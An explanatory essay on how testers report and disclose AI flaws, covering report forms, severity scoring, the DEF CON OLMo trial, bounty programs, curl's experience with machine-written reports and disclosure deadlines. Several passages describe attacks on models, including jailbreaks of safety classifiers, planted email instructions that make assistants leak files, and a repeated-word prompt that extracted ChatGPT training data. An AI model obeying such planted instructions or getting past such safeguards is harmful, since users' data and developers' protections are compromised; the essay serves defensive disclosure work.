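Suppose a tester finds a harmless flaw in Pantry, an invented cooking chatbot. Its maker, Millbrook, runs it on Heron 2, a model from another invented company, Lindale. When users ask Pantry to halve a recipe with quantities written as words ("one and a half cups"), it sometimes leaves one ingredient at the full amount.

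| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Pantry sometimes fails to halve one ingredient when a recipe gives quantities in words |
| System and version | Pantry website, free account; the help page names Heron 2 but no dated version |
| Conditions | October 5 and 6, 2026, from Ireland, in English; a new chat for each recipe, memory off |
| Observed rate | 18 of 300 recipes, or 6% (95% interval: 3.8 to 9.3%); 1 of 300 when the same recipes used digits |
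| Rule broken | The help page promises that Pantry "scales every ingredient" |
| Who could be harmed | Home cooks, who may spoil a meal; no known cases |
| Reproduction material | All 600 prompts and answers with times and conversation identifiers; the grading rule; three recipes that failed repeatedly |
| Other systems likely affected | Another app that runs on Heron 2 failed on 4 of 50 recipes; other developers' models not tested |
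| Publication | Nothing published yet; the tester would like to publish after a fix |

The entries on version and conditions matter because one model can reach users in many forms. Developers gave Longpre and colleagues the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes. People use it through a website, an API or another company's product. Some developers also want to know the reporter's country, because their legal duties depend on it.

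The conversation identifiers let Millbrook find the chats in its own logs, so it doesn't have to trust the tester's transcript. The comparison with digits helps the engineers because it suggests the system has trouble with numbers written as words. The result from the second app suggests the fault is in Heron 2, so the tester should send the report to Lindale as well as Millbrook.

If the help page had promised nothing, the tester could still argue that halving a recipe obviously means halving every ingredient. That kind of argument works for arithmetic, but it would be much weaker for a complaint that Pantry recommends too much meat. The tester would then need to explain whose expectation its recommendations violate.

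Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how quickly they must act. Only two of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, CERT/CC's and Google's, include this question, so testers should volunteer the information.

Reporters generally want a short form, while recipients want a detailed one. The forms in the survey range from 7 fields for OpenAI's security reports to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A report can satisfy both sides if it opens with a brief summary and puts the details below. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer likewise asks for a first paragraph in which a human briefly explains the problem, followed by the full report.

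### Scoring severity

Reporters tend to overstate the severity of their findings. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that at curl it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. A shared scoring system should help reporters and recipients agree on severity, but CVSS, the usual one for software, does not fit a flaw like Pantry's.

CVSS 3.1 was still the most used version when *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) appeared, although version 4.0 already existed. Its score has two parts. The first measures damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each worth 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high:

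Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

The second measures how easily an attacker can use the flaw. It multiplies values for the attack's route (AV), its complexity (AC), the privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). For a flaw that is easy to reach over the internet without special privileges, but only when a user takes part, this gives

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.8

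The base score is zero if the impact is zero. Otherwise, if the damage stays within one component, the base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

Pantry leaks no data and keeps running, so the confidentiality (C) and availability (A) impacts are both 0. A strict scorer could defend an overall score of 0, because integrity normally refers to unauthorized changes to data and nobody has changed any. Others could defend 4.3 by treating a wrong quantity as a small loss of integrity, or 6.5 by treating it as a large one.

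The formula also leaves out most of what Millbrook needs to know. It does not account for the 6 percent failure rate, except perhaps as a reason to call the attack complex, or for the number of people who halve recipes. It does not distinguish a flat cake from an injury, so a chatbot that made the same mistake with doses of medicine could receive the same score.

CVSS also has gaps for attacks on AI services. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) notes that version 3.1 has no direct way to describe an attack that runs up the provider's computing bill or traps an agent in an endless loop. It describes version 4.0 as better suited to such services because that version covers an attack's requirements and surroundings in more detail. The added detail would help with these attacks but not with the Pantry case, which involves no attacker.

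Another option is the Risk Rating method of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. It combines likelihood with impact and, unlike CVSS, considers how skilled an attacker must be. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored the same attacks on language models both ways. The ratings often matched, but one attack was "medium" (4.3) under CVSS and "low" under OWASP's method. An OWASP project has begun to extend CVSS with factors for AI agents, such as how independently they act.

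For flaws that arise in ordinary use, keeping the components separate is probably better. Longpre and colleagues designed a form with separate fields for severity and how common the flaw is, and a list of harms that includes psychological and economic damage. A company can combine these with its own usage figures. If Pantry's users halve 10,000 such recipes a day, a 6 percent rate means about 600 wrong answers. The tester can supply the rate and describe the harm, but only Millbrook knows how many recipes people halve.

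### What made reports hard to judge at DEF CON

The largest public trial of flaw reports took place at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2024. It tested the procedure Cattell and colleagues proposed, in which testers report behavior that contradicts the developer's model card. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful prompts and answers. The organizers deliberately wrote a card with claims that the model could not meet.

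According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants submitted 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged whether each reported flaw was significant, was supported by the evidence and violated the documentation. Several panel members wrote the paper, so it describes the judges' difficulties in more detail than the participants'.

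The panel rejected reports most often for giving only one example of a failure the developers already knew about. One example would have been enough to prove a software vulnerability, but the panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure, which most of the hackers had never had to produce.

During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. The smaller bounty kept people interested, but it also rewarded them for mass-producing jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for these. Each rejection frustrated one security engineer, but he kept revising his reports after talking to the judges. He won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in all. Apart from his bonus, the money could have covered at most twelve $500 bounties, so the panel can have accepted few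 of the 200 reports as showing a systematic failure.

Participants also could not see how the system's components were connected. While reviewing reports, the panel discovered that the event's setup was more permissive than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system did not insert a fixed refusal. It prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore. Many reports therefore reflected this setting, directly or indirectly, and the same two models might have passed if they had been set up differently.

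Even with a complete transcript, the panel often had to use its judgment to decide whether an answer was harmful. Some requests were acceptable or dangerous depending on why the user was asking, and some images or statements are illegal in one country and celebrated in another. Other reports required knowledge of law or chemistry. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. Such a ban would be honest, but a company could also use it as an easy way to make a whole category of complaints invalid.

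One of the most useful reports came from a participant with a background in policy research, who showed without a jailbreak that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. Its developers had disclaimed that use, but in a document the participants hadn't received. The institute added the disclaimer to the model card, which warns careful users, but the model behaved as before.

The event's software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not submit only the failures. It had no way for them to label answers as safe or unsafe. McGregor and colleagues call such labels the most valuable feature to add, because without them participants had to describe their grading in free text. They also write that the event would have failed without staff who could talk to participants in person. A company that receives reports through a web form would need to replace those conversations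 with good examples and quick replies.

### Where to send a report

Many AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. The table lists the main channels.

| Channel | Accepts | Rejects or redirects | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's security address | Vulnerabilities in its own products | Most complaints about a model's answers | The security team investigates; Anthropic's form allows anonymous reports |
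| Developer's safety or model-behavior address | Harmful answers and breaches of its content rules | Security holes | OpenAI's form offers no route to publication |
| Bounty program | Whatever its published scope lists | Everything else, often including jailbreaks | The developer may pay |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any company's products | Flaws without a security consequence | It can contact the companies and publish a note; it allows anonymous reports |
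| CVE program | Vulnerabilities that damage confidentiality, integrity or availability | Biased or false answers in ordinary use | The vulnerability gets a public identifier, but the program does not arrange the repair |
| AI Incident Database | Harmful events, mainly ones the news media have covered | Private findings with no public account are a poor fit | The database publishes a record; it allows anonymous reports |
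| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Security, ethics and performance failures in any AI system | Has no process for passing reports to developers | The database publishes a record |

Only 3 of the 12 systems in the survey accept anonymous reports. Anonymity matters most to testers when the developer has not offered them a safe harbor.

A reporter usually applies for a CVE identifier to a numbering authority, an organization that assigns identifiers within its own area, often for its own products. The authority has an interest in playing down flaws in its products, but it cannot easily suppress a real vulnerability. Stenberg explains that the program has an appeals process, and that if curl refuses to issue an identifier for a real vulnerability, somebody else will.

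The report of the Pantry flaw should go to Millbrook's model-behavior team, if it has one, and to Lindale's. CERT/CC and the CVE program would have no reason to accept it. The tester could later submit it to AVID as a performance failure, which would create a public record but would not alert either company.

If a flaw combines bad behavior with a security weakness, the security address is usually the better first choice, because delay does more harm when security is involved. Two of OpenAI's bounty teams transfer reports to each other, which makes choosing the wrong one less risky.

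### What bounties pay for

OpenAI's original bounty, which the firm Bugcrowd runs, pays for security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's newer Safety Bug Bounty also accepts issues that are not security vulnerabilities if OpenAI considers them a meaningful risk of abuse or harm. A third, invitation-only program pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat the company's biosafety tests. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on a whole set of forbidden questions.

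The next table compares these programs with those of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The amounts marked 2025 are those the companies announced that year.

| Program | Pays for | Leaves out | Top award |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Access to data or functions beyond a user's permissions, among other vulnerabilities | Safety problems, which go to the program below | $100,000 (2025) |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked data, forbidden actions at scale | General jailbreaks; content-rule bypasses without demonstrable harm; widely known problems | $7,500 |
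| OpenAI, biology (private) | Universal jailbreaks of its biosafety challenge | Other subjects | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety (private) | Universal jailbreaks in high-risk subjects | Ordinary bad answers | $25,000 (2025) |
| Google, AI products | Prompt injection, theft of model parameters and other attacks on security or privacy | Content violations, which have a separate form | $30,000 with bonuses (2025) |
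| Microsoft, Copilot | Security vulnerabilities in its Copilot assistants | Prompt attacks that affect only the attacker | $30,000 (2025) |

The largest awards are for flaws that let someone steal data, hijack systems or get help with weapons. A tester who shows that a chatbot gives women worse career advice would probably earn nothing from any of these programs. One possible exception, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, is that OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take a specific step to fix them. The second condition is hard to meet for bias, since the remedy may be to retrain the model.

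The $7,500 figure comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which says the top award requires a severe, consistently reproducible problem and clear recommendations for fixing it. OpenAI also expects reported attacks on agents to work about half the time, according to Particle News' *openai launches safety bug bounty to catch ai abuse*. Both articles are secondhand summaries of OpenAI's rules.

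Such a threshold keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it can exclude dangerous attacks. An attacker who plants instructions in an email can send more than one. If an attack works 10 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, ten emails have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A lower threshold, with more runs to confirm the rate, would make more sense for attacks that are easy to repeat.

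The companies publish little about results. Particle News reports that OpenAI's security program rewarded 409 issues between April 2023 and the launch of the safety program. Google said in October 2025 that it had paid more than $430,000 for reports on AI products over two years. Microsoft paid $1.6 million in a 2025 competition that covered cloud services as well as AI. These totals show that outsiders find problems worth paying for, but not how many valid reports the companies rejected as out of scope.

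Anthropic published more detail about a public challenge in February 2025. It had built Constitutional Classifiers, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs against written rules about what is allowed. In an earlier private test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype for a reward of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic developed a version that refused fewer.

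Anthropic then let the public attack a demonstration version for a week. Participants had to get answers to eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. Anthropic paid the winners a total of $55,000.

The public challenge found what the private test had missed, but the system had changed in between, so this does not prove that a larger group of testers is better. It shows that a clean result from one group guarantees little about the next version. The challenge was also cheap for the company. The prizes came to about $15 per hour of work, and 335 of the 339 participants received nothing.

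### When one flaw affects many developers

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI partly so that testers could fill in one form instead of a separate one for each affected developer. The system suggests recipients based on the affected models, then can send the report to the developers, coordinators and databases the tester selects, in a format their software can read. Testers can also download the report and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default, which makes it less attractive to thieves than a central archive of unrepaired flaws.

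A coordinator finds the right contact at each company, sends out the report, answers questions, persuades slow recipients to respond and arranges a common publication date. CERT/CC has done this for software since 1988, and its AI cases show where that experience carries over.

In January 2024, CERT/CC published a note on LeftoverLocals, a weakness in graphics chips that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, including parts of a chatbot's answers. The researchers had worked with CERT/CC and the affected manufacturers for several months beforehand. The flaw involved AI but was otherwise a conventional vulnerability, with identifiable manufacturers who could patch it.

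CERT/CC had more difficulty with flaws in the models. In 2020 it published a note warning that attackers could fool classifiers trained with gradient descent. Much of machine learning uses this method, so there were too many companies to notify, and there was no patch for them to install. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreak techniques that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A coordinator could identify these companies, but each had to develop its own defense.

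Developers can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A private agreement makes it easier for rivals to exchange details they would not publish. But an outside tester usually cannot tell whether a company passed a report on, and a developer outside the forum has no right to receive it. The survey by Longpre and colleagues, published after the agreement, found little sign of such sharing.

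*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends dedicated centers for AI disclosure. Organizations would subscribe to tags, so Meta would receive every report about Llama 3.3 and a government agency every report about cybersecurity. The argument for such a center is strongest for flaws that CERT/CC does not handle. If several models give the same dangerous medical advice, no established coordinator has the job of telling all the developers. A specialized center could also employ people who can judge statistical evidence.

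There are also good arguments against such a center. Holding unfixed jailbreaks for every leading model would make it a valuable target for spies and criminals. It would have to decide who deserves an early warning, and for an open-weight model that could include hundreds of hosting companies, some of them unknown to the center. It might also add paperwork and delay for vulnerabilities that CERT/CC already handles.

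It seems better to leave vulnerabilities with CERT/CC, give it more AI expertise, and create a new service only for flaws outside its scope. Reports of those flaws are usually less useful to attackers, so the new service would hold fewer secrets. Neither arrangement would help much if companies could not keep up with the reports they received, and a system that can send one report to dozens of recipients could add to their workload by distributing worthless ones.

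### Reports written by machines

The curl project has kept unusually open records of how its bounty program changed when AI models made reports almost effortless to write. From 2019 to late 2024, about 15 percent of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent as people submitted convincing but false reports that AI models had written. Three or four volunteers and staff each spent at least half an hour on every report. The project therefore spent at least about 10 hours of work for each real vulnerability when 15 percent of reports were valid, and more than 30 hours when fewer than 5 percent were.

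LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day under a new name. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 the project closed its bounty, which had paid more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities.

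The false reports nearly disappeared soon after, but the workload grew. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, reports arrived in the spring at about twice the rate of 2025, and 15 to 16 percent described real vulnerabilities. Nearly all showed signs of AI use. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Ending the bounty evidently did not reduce the total number of reports. It may have reduced false ones by discouraging people who were only after money, but AI tools were also improving, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

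Correct reports are harder to deal with than nonsense because the team cannot dismiss them. The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, as announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The follow-up post, *What the bliss taught us* (2026), calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. A pause can protect volunteers from exhaustion, but anyone who finds a serious flaw during it has to wait to report it, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

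By October, the project had been through a particularly bad week with about 10 reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. It then changed its disclosure policy. Since October 26, reporters have had to submit vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Reports of high or critical vulnerabilities remain private. More than 90 percent of the submissions in recent years fell below "high". Stenberg acknowledges that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the less severe flaws, but he sees no way to avoid this.

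A few days later, the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic's AI searches free software for security problems. The curl team had signed up for it. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
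| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, so its analysis of the code was good. It was poor at identifying which problems count as vulnerabilities, although the curl team had recently raised its standard for them. In the one completely wrong finding, the proposed change would have introduced the weakness it was supposed to remove. Users had never run into many of the bugs. Stenberg writes that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

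AI developers have far more staff than curl, but machine-written reports about a model's behavior may be harder for them to check. A curl maintainer can run the commands in a report and see whether the program crashes, but a chatbot may refuse a request today that it answered yesterday, and anyone can invent a transcript. Conversation identifiers solve much of this problem for hosted models, because the developer's software can confirm that the exchange took place before anyone has to read the report. If the tester ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no log of the exchange and has to repeat the test.

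Developers can also avoid paying for the number of reports. At DEF CON, a $50 reward for single jailbreaks brought in more of them within a day than the judges wanted, and an AI model can now generate such prompts much faster than the hackers there could. If a bounty requires a measured failure rate and a comparison case, each report is harder to produce but quicker to judge. This requirement also favors people who know some statistics, so developers should keep a simpler, unpaid channel open for everyone else.

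## Deciding when and how much to publish

After reporting a flaw privately, a tester has to decide when to tell the public and how much to reveal. If Ana publishes her results on dieting advice, parents can warn their children, other researchers can repeat her test, and the developer has to answer questions from customers and journalists. Criminals would gain almost nothing from her post. A post explaining how to make an email assistant leak files would have the same benefits, but thieves could also use it.

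The damage from such a post depends partly on whether defenders act before attackers do. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study that compared how fast attackers exploited software vulnerabilities with how fast companies patched them. Attackers were ahead in about nine of the 15 months studied and defenders in six. Some companies did not or could not install a patch in time, no matter when it was released. The researchers concluded that the timing of the release of exploit code (a working program for the attack) can help either attackers or defenders.

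### Deadlines for software flaws

A finder who promises to stay silent until the vendor is ready may wait indefinitely, so many finders set a deadline. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the coordinator CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It considers this already a hard deadline for a large organization to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also argues that if no responsible body published unfixed flaws, finders would often feel compelled to publish them to force vendors to act. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

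Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, followed a more generous schedule from 2021. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, the team published details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. For example, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77. If day 90 passed without a patch, the team published anyway, unless it granted a short grace period.

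In November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after the report in every ordinary case. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives three reasons. Language models make it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the embargo. They also let attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret after the patch protects nobody. The team also now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves no time to negotiate over each one.

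Some invented numbers show how much the first reason matters. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance each month of finding the flaw independently, the chance of discovery during a three-month embargo is 14 percent. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 30 percent, the three-month figure rises to 66 percent, and shortening the embargo to one month would cut it to 30 percent. But the shorter embargo helps only if the vendor also finishes the repair sooner. Otherwise, publication reveals an unrepaired flaw to attackers.

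Vendors doubt that they can meet a 30-day deadline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, they told Project Zero that an immediate change could expose unfixed bugs, force them to fix the bugs it reports before more severe ones, or lead some vendors to stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Project Zero's gradual schedule addresses the vendors' worry about exposing unfixed bugs better than Hutchins's worry about burnout.

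Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for flaws its models find in other people's software. From January 2027, the deadline will be 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 for all. Project Zero sets one deadline because severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. But Anthropic's distinction seems sensible for a finder that reports flaws of every kind, because attackers can do more harm with severe flaws and a vendor with too few engineers has to choose which flaws to fix first.

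Anthropic has also had trouble keeping its existing deadline. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent. That figure suggests that repairs are falling far behind discoveries, though it is not a failure rate because some of the reports were only days old. In June the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without being published. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic is now allowing another 30 days for overdue high and critical flaws. The extension spares users a sudden release of details about unpatched flaws, but vendors may take the next deadline less seriously.

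### OpenAI's open-ended policy

OpenAI also searches other people's software for flaws, but it does not set a deadline. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it reports privately and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent in five situations:

- There is credible evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw.
- The vendor is unreachable or unresponsive.
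- The vendor has not acted diligently or is unlikely to act.
- Publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest.
- The law requires publication.

It may also inform government agencies and emergency response teams without the vendor's consent.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that the company's models will probably find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to repair. Project Zero and Anthropic started from the same trend but reached the opposite conclusion because they gave more weight to attackers who have similar tools. Their argument is stronger for flaws that a model can find easily, while OpenAI's is stronger when a few volunteers have to repair something complicated.

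OpenAI's approach leaves vendors unable to plan for publication. The "public interest" ground is broad enough to justify publishing almost any serious flaw, and nothing obliges OpenAI to publish one. OpenAI also claims a freedom to publish that its own testers have often lacked, since the contracts it excerpted in 2025 required testers to get its written approval to publish.

| Who publishes | Deadline | After a patch | If attackers already use the flaw |
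|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, patched or not | No fixed extra wait | Usually sooner |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | Details 30 days after the patch | 7 days |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | 90 days, then 60, then 30, patched or not | No extra wait | A separate Google policy |
| Anthropic, flaws reported in 2026 | 90 days | Full details 45 days after the patch | 7 days |
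| Anthropic, flaws reported from 2027 | 30 or 45 days | Full details 30 days after the patch | 7 days |
| OpenAI | None | Usually with the vendor's consent | It may publish without consent |

These two AI companies' policies cover flaws in other organizations' software. They set no waiting period for outsiders who report a flaw in Claude or ChatGPT, so people who test a model's behavior usually have to propose a publication date themselves.

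### Evidence that disclosure speeds up patches

The economic argument for a deadline is that a vendor bears only part of the harm its customers suffer. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a public body that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. In the model, a vendor left alone typically patches later than is best for society, and the public body can speed up the patch by shortening the secret period.

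*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that tracked vulnerabilities, to estimate how disclosure affects the time until a vendor releases a patch. Disclosure made a vendor 137 percent more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), puts the increase in the likelihood of patching at nearly two and a half times.

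These multiples compare daily patching rates, so on any given day a vendor was about 2.4 times as likely to patch an unpatched flaw if it was public. If the daily chance stayed constant, a 29-day gain would mean the average wait fell from about 50 days to about 21. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than commercial vendors. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because they take reports from an established coordinator more seriously.

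The effect is large, but nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, so published flaws may have differed from secret ones in ways that also affected how fast vendors worked. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted how long the flaws in this data survived and questioned the belief that publicity hurries vendors. A simple plot can disagree with an adjusted estimate if, for example, finders mostly kept severe flaws private. Vendors would then patch those flaws faster because they were severe, which would hide the effect of publicity. The study's estimate is therefore better evidence than the plot, but it depends on how well the researchers accounted for such differences.

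The data, from 2001 to 2003, also compares public flaws with secret ones, so it cannot show whether a 30-day deadline works better than a 90-day one. Project Zero's record is more recent but has no comparison group. In 2020 its manager, Tim Willis, said that vendors fixed 97.7 percent of its reported flaws within 90 days, according to TechRadar's *Google Project Zero changes rules on revealing cyberattacks*. So vendors could nearly always meet the deadline before AI tools multiplied the reports.

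### When no complete fix exists

Publicity can make a vendor fix a flaw sooner only if the vendor knows how to fix it. It may well speed up partial defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, but not a complete fix, because nobody has invented one. It may even encourage a developer to block the published examples and announce that it has solved the problem. Arora and colleagues could take patch dates from their records, but the date of such a "patch" would be weak evidence that users were safer.

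Publicity puts pressure on developers that have something to lose, which is less certain with biased answers than with leaked data. An embargo on a simple jailbreak is likely to fail early, because people often post such prompts online. However, a fix to a hosted model reaches everyone at once, and attackers cannot download it to study what changed. Testers therefore have less reason to wait after the fix than they would with installed software.

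An early warning can be more useful when users have a partial fix. Customers who know that an assistant is vulnerable to planted instructions can disconnect it from their email. In the model by Arora, Telang and Xu, the public body should shorten the secret period when some users can protect themselves. They add that this can make society worse off, because users who cannot protect themselves remain exposed.

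The best-known early case in AI closely followed the software timetable. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output passages from its training data. They discovered this on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later, on November 28. OpenAI had time to block the request, but blocking it does not remove the memorized text from the model, and someone may find another way to extract it. A longer embargo would have left users unaware of that risk without guaranteeing a better fix.

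In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of reports on AI tools, mainly coding assistants that can run commands on a programmer's computer. *Wrap Up*, on his blog Embrace The Red, lists 29 posts on products including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Jules. He had reported the flaws privately first. According to the blog's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), many vendors fixed flaws quickly, some within days, but others ignored reports for months, and a few stopped answering. Some flaws were still unfixed when the series began, but Rehberger's summaries do not give the number.

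According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), one purpose of the series was to expose unresponsive vendors and prompt them to act. A private report had been enough for the vendors that fixed flaws within days. It is harder to tell whether the publicity worked on the others, because Rehberger also thought some vendors were unsure how to deal with prompt injection at all. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called the series "fantastic and horrifying" and noted that people had been discussing such attacks for almost three years. Daily posts on many products showed that the weakness existed across the industry, whereas a single report would have made it look like one company's mistake.

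### Between silence and full detail

A tester can announce that a flaw exists without describing it. Willis (2025) introduced this step at Project Zero in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. For example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. Companies that build on the product can prepare for an update, and the public can see how long the vendor takes. An attacker learns little from the name of a huge software library. The same announcement about a chatbot's new email feature would be riskier, because anyone could start typing attacks into it.

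Before Anthropic publishes the full description of a finding, it publishes a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the description. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the description from the hash, and changing even one letter gives a different hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) tells readers to check a finding by downloading the published description, calculating its hash and comparing it with the earlier entry. A match proves that Anthropic had already written the description when the hash appeared. Independent testers could use the same method to protect their credit for a discovery during an embargo. If the secret is a short prompt, they should add a long random string before calculating the hash, or others could test guesses against it.

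Users don't learn from either method how often a flaw occurs. A tester can show them by publishing the failure rate, the number of runs and the grading rules, but not the inputs. Users and journalists can then judge how serious the problem is, and attackers still have to find a working prompt. However, other researchers cannot repeat the test, and a developer can dismiss the result as a product of badly chosen prompts. The tester can answer that objection by showing the inputs to an independent reviewer.

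CERT/CC gives advance information to trusted people who can contribute to a solution, sometimes including vendors whose products are not affected. A vetted group like this can check a finding and prepare defenses, but every new member makes a leak more likely, and those outside it remain exposed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to a model skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, faced this objection. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that the partners had originally asked for confidentiality, and that Anthropic loosened the agreements in May 2026 so that they could share findings more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for this because the program excluded most financial supervisors. A vetted group works better if its members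 agree from the start on when they may tell others.

Testers can also wait until the developer retires the model and then publish everything. This suits a set of working jailbreaks that researchers want to study but users don't need to see. Waiting is a poor way to warn people, because those at risk were using the model before its retirement. Before publishing, testers should try the jailbreaks on newer models, where they may still work, and check whether any hosting company still offers the old one.

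### A procedure for four kinds of flaw

A tester can settle most of these choices by answering four questions in order:

1. Are attackers already using the flaw, or are its details public? If so, warn users at once and give the developer days to respond, not months.
2. What can the developer realistically repair, and how long should that take? Propose a publication date on that basis in the first report.
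3. What do users need to know to protect themselves? Publish at least that much on the agreed date, whether or not a fix exists.
4. What would attackers gain from the remaining details? Withhold only what would still be dangerous, and let someone independent check it.

Suppose an assistant leaks files when it reads a malicious email, and no one has exploited the flaw yet. The developer can repair the product on its own servers, so 45 days is a reasonable deadline, with two more weeks if it shows real progress. Once a retest confirms the fix, the tester can publish everything, including the email. A difficult repair may take longer, as with EchoLeak, which took Microsoft about four months to fix. If the deadline passes before the flaw is fixed, the tester should name the product and tell customers which feature to switch off, but keep the malicious email private a while longer.

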